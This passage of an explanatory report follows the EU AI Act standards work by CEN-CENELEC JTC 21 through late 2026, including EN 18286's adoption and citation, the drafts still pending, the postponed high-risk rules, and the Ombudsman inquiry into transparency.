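Within JTC 21, the chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. ETUC did not describe the plan's contents, but the work reported a month later looked closer to the ordinary process than the Boards' announcement had suggested. JTC 21 was launching internal committee ballots on both parts of the trustworthiness framework before sending them to Enquiry. A new delivery calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments, and its key listed comment-resolution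 meetings, so JTC 21 may have planned to deal with at least some Enquiry comments before publication.

The early effect on speed was mixed. Work on the trustworthiness framework accelerated, and JTC 21 expected to start the two Enquiries on 23 January and 11 February 2026. The working drafts on datasets and bias, which ETUC had tentatively expected in December 2025, slipped to "late 2025, early 2026". Neither ETUC newsletter from those months reported an appeal against the October decision or any move by the Boards to amend or withdraw it.

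CEN and CENELEC have since decided to make part of the shortcut permanent. From the first quarter of 2027, committees will normally publish a standard directly after a positive Enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. The general rule is less severe than the one for AI, because the committee must consider all the comments, and a Formal Vote follows if it agrees to technical changes. A change planned for the end of 2026 will shorten that vote from eight weeks to four. The committee will have six weeks after the Enquiry to choose the next step, and if it does not reply, the Management Centre will go ahead with publication.

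In October 2026, the Commission also proposed changing the law behind its requests for standards, to set clearer deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications, The Brussels Times reported. The change would also let companies use interim results to help show that they comply before a full standard is ready.

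## What had been delivered by late 2026, and who checks the work

By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had produced one AI Act standard with legal effect, EN 18286 on quality management. The standards on the other nine subjects in the Commission's request were still in draft that summer. In July, the EU postponed the high-risk rules that these standards support.

### EN 18286, the first standard to gain legal effect

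Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. EN 18286 gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining one. It applies in any sector and belongs to a set of related standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) states that it also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. A company can set up its management system now, but much of the detail on those four subjects will come from standards that JTC 21 has not finished.

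In the table, the Enquiry's start date comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, and the adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

| Step | Date | Time since the deadline of 30 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opened | 30 October 2025 | 6 months |
| CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard | 12 July 2026 | 14½ months |
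| CEN and CENELEC announced its publication | 30 July 2026 | 15 months |
| Citation took effect | 14 October 2026 | 17½ months |

The deadline was for delivery by CEN and CENELEC, so the fairest measure of their delay is the time to adoption, which came 14½ months after the original deadline and 10½ months after the revised deadline of 31 August 2025. But they met the Technical Boards' later target of the fourth quarter of 2026. In *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, Prickett had told compliance managers to expect the final version by the end of that year.

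It is unclear whether JTC 21 used the shortened route and published the standard without a Formal Vote. A 12-week Enquiry would have ended around 22 January 2026, about 24 weeks before adoption, which left time for 16 weeks of work on comments and an eight-week Formal Vote. The committee could probably have finished by the spring if it had set every comment aside and skipped the vote. The dates therefore suggest that it dealt with at least some comments, although preparing the final text may explain part of the gap.

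The Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It announced the citation on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. Citation shifts the burden of proof, according to the Commission's guide to AI standards. If a provider follows a cited standard, a public authority that doubts the provider's compliance has to disprove it.

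It is less certain how far this applies to quality management than it will be for the other subjects. In the preamble to its 2025 request, the European Commission linked the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The Commission has nevertheless treated the presumption as available for Article 17, since it assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could provide it.

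### The other nine subjects

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Some of them were not part of the Commission's request, such as EN 18274, published in 2026, which covers the competence of professional AI ethicists.

The table below combines the July list with ETUC's reports from late 2025. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European Standard.

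| Subject | Draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In draft in July 2026, after a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In draft in July 2026; JTC 21 had expected working drafts around the start of the year |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In draft in July 2026; Enquiry planned for early 2026 |
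| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In draft in July 2026; Enquiry planned for early 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In draft in July 2026; Enquiry planned for early 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (two subjects) | A further part of the trustworthiness framework | Enquiry planned for early 2026; not among the major drafts listed in July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In draft in July 2026, after a rewrite that began in late 2025 |
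| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In draft in July 2026 |

A text keeps its "prEN" prefix until publication, so "in draft" can describe texts at very different stages. The drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight may have been nearly finished in July if their Enquiries began on time. Those on datasets and bias were probably much further behind.

EN 18286 took eight and a half months from the start of its Enquiry to adoption. At that pace, a draft had to enter Enquiry by mid-June 2026 for CEN and CENELEC to adopt it before the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

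### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The missing standards were central to the case for postponement. As ETUC reported, the Commission's original proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The rules would still have applied from fixed final dates if these were not ready.

The argument for waiting is mainly about cost and legal certainty for companies, but delay also leaves people affected by high-risk systems without the Act's protections for longer.

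Linking the law to the standards also had a serious drawback, because companies that must obey the rules help write the standards, and slow drafting could have delayed their obligations until the final dates.

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's research service therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

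These are now fixed dates. Finishing the standards early would not bring the rules forward, and missing another target would not postpone them.

The steps from Enquiry to citation could use up much of the extra time. EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the start of its Enquiry to citation. A draft that takes as long must enter its Enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the first rules take effect. Companies would still have no time to apply the cited standard before that date.

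### What happens if standards are still missing

The Commission has two possible substitutes, common specifications and guidance. Common specifications would give companies a presumption of conformity, as a cited standard does. Guidance would help them understand the law but would not give them that legal protection.

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) allows common specifications when harmonised standards are late, do not comply with the request or insufficiently address fundamental rights. If a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before turning to common specifications. This only partly excuses CEN and CENELEC, because the Commission's representatives attributed much of the delay to a shortage of experts.

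In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission explained its reluctance to write common specifications by saying that it valued standards as a reflection of the state of the art and of consensus among industry and society, and that it would keep supporting JTC 21. Any guidance or other help for companies would have to be available when the rules took effect. In its proposal to postpone the rules, the Commission also said it was preparing further guidance and digital tools.

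The Commission promised to reconsider common specifications if finished standards fail its assessment, but not if standards are late. If the risk management standard is still missing in December 2027, for example, a provider might have official advice on Article 9 but no presumption of conformity.

### How the Commission checks the standards

The Commission relies on outside consultants to assess most harmonised standards, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff in the AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre. They apply the consultants' checklist, which they had already tried on the drafts in February 2025.

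The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The observers attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but do not write the standards. The Commission argued that this helps it find faults early, and that late rejections and further revisions had been common when it relied on outside consultants.

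The arrangement makes late surprises less likely. But the unit that follows the drafting also provides expertise for the final assessment, and its officials may find it harder to reject a text they have advised on for years. An outside assessor would not have that problem but might know less about AI or the Act.

The checklist also suits some of the AI standards better than others. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 18286 is a quality management standard, which is largely about how a company organises its work, so the Commission must have applied this criterion flexibly. It cited the standard about three months after its adoption.

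Even after a standard has been cited, a member state or the European Parliament can object under Regulation 1025/2012 that it does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it covers. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### The complaint about secrecy and industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory thought these checks were not enough. In questions to the Commission, the group objected that the standards process had no meeting minutes or list of participants and placed participants under extensive confidentiality rules. The Commission answered the questions in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). The group complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry (case 1974/2025/MIK) on 26 September.

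The group wanted the Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups. The rules would make minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations public, and require consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represented. The group also asked for a better balance of interests, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work.

#### The two court rulings

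The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, partly because of the Commission's role, which includes "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies and checking the final drafts before citation. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

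The Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the results, but said the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It listed improvements it said it had made since *James Elliott*, including a handbook on standardisation and a new template for requests, but the handbook it cited dates from 2015, a year before the judgment. It also cited CEN and CENELEC's duty to report every six months as evidence of monitoring, although its own 2025 request had shortened the interval to three months.

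On disclosure, the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal. It concluded that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not cover drafts, minutes and agendas, and said that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This is a reasonable reading of a judgment about finished standards, but it does not address the wider objection that the important choices are made before a standard is finished.

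Under the Commission's argument, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Commission cited it, so a member of the public should be able to obtain it through an access request. Commercial sellers still offer it, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a PDF that customers can download after purchase.

#### Who holds the records

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. It later told the Ombudsman that CEN-CENELEC kept the committee's documents on an internal platform, which showed only the national body that had appointed each expert.

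Five officials from the AI Office unit, and a few others, nevertheless had access to JTC 21's folders on that platform. Commission staff could therefore follow the committee's work through documents that the Commission did not consider itself to hold and could not release on request.

CEN-CENELEC's rules add to the secrecy. Working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what. CEN and CENELEC responded that they had done more than was customary to inform the public about the AI standards, through a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter that ETUC coordinates. They also pointed to the open Enquiry. These measures help people follow the work, but they do not show which companies' employees wrote a particular passage.

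#### Whether industry dominates

The Commission had no official statistics on whom the experts represented, so it relied on JTC 21's survey of March 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check the full results, which are on the internal platform. The Commission reported a majority for groups outside industry, but it counted "independents" in that majority, and these could be the consultants whose clients Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to identify.

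The Commission also defended a central role for industry, arguing that drafting requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. It rejected the rules for expert groups because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This is a strong argument against the ban, but it gives little reason not to publish affiliations, since a company's employee could declare the connection and still take part. On publication, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

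Public money makes participation less unequal. The Commission gives the four stakeholder organisations annual grants for their standards work on all subjects. These average €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. It also funds individual experts through StandICT.eu, a fellowship programme that has paid out more than €7 million. The programme planned to focus its next call on AI and harmonised standards. Other civil society groups, including 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit, are active in JTC 21.

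#### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied with the Commission's first reply. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she wrote that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest also required disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss how the Commission would handle requests for such documents and whether it could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

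The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she wrote that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. It was also working to increase civil society participation.

Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her public notice two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised this point in its headline. The suggestions are not binding, but if the Commission needs a new request for the remaining AI standards after February 2027, it could use that request to ask CEN and CENELEC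 for more openness.

### The October 2026 proposal

In October 2026 the Commission proposed revising the standardisation rules, mainly so that standards are produced faster. Parliament and the Council would have to approve the changes. The proposal's clearer deadlines alone would probably not have delivered the AI standards on time, since the 2023 request already set a precise date. Even the proposed average of four years per standard is more than twice as long as that request allowed.

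The plan to let companies use interim results as evidence of compliance could matter more. For example, a company might be able to rely on parts of an advanced draft on risk management while JTC 21 settled the rest. CEN and CENELEC would then face more pressure to produce sound drafts early, since companies could use them before the final vote.

It would also weaken one of the Commission's arguments for keeping drafting documents confidential. The Commission told the Ombudsman that drafts have no legal effect before citation. If the law lets companies use drafts as evidence of compliance, the public will have a stronger claim to see them and know who wrote them.
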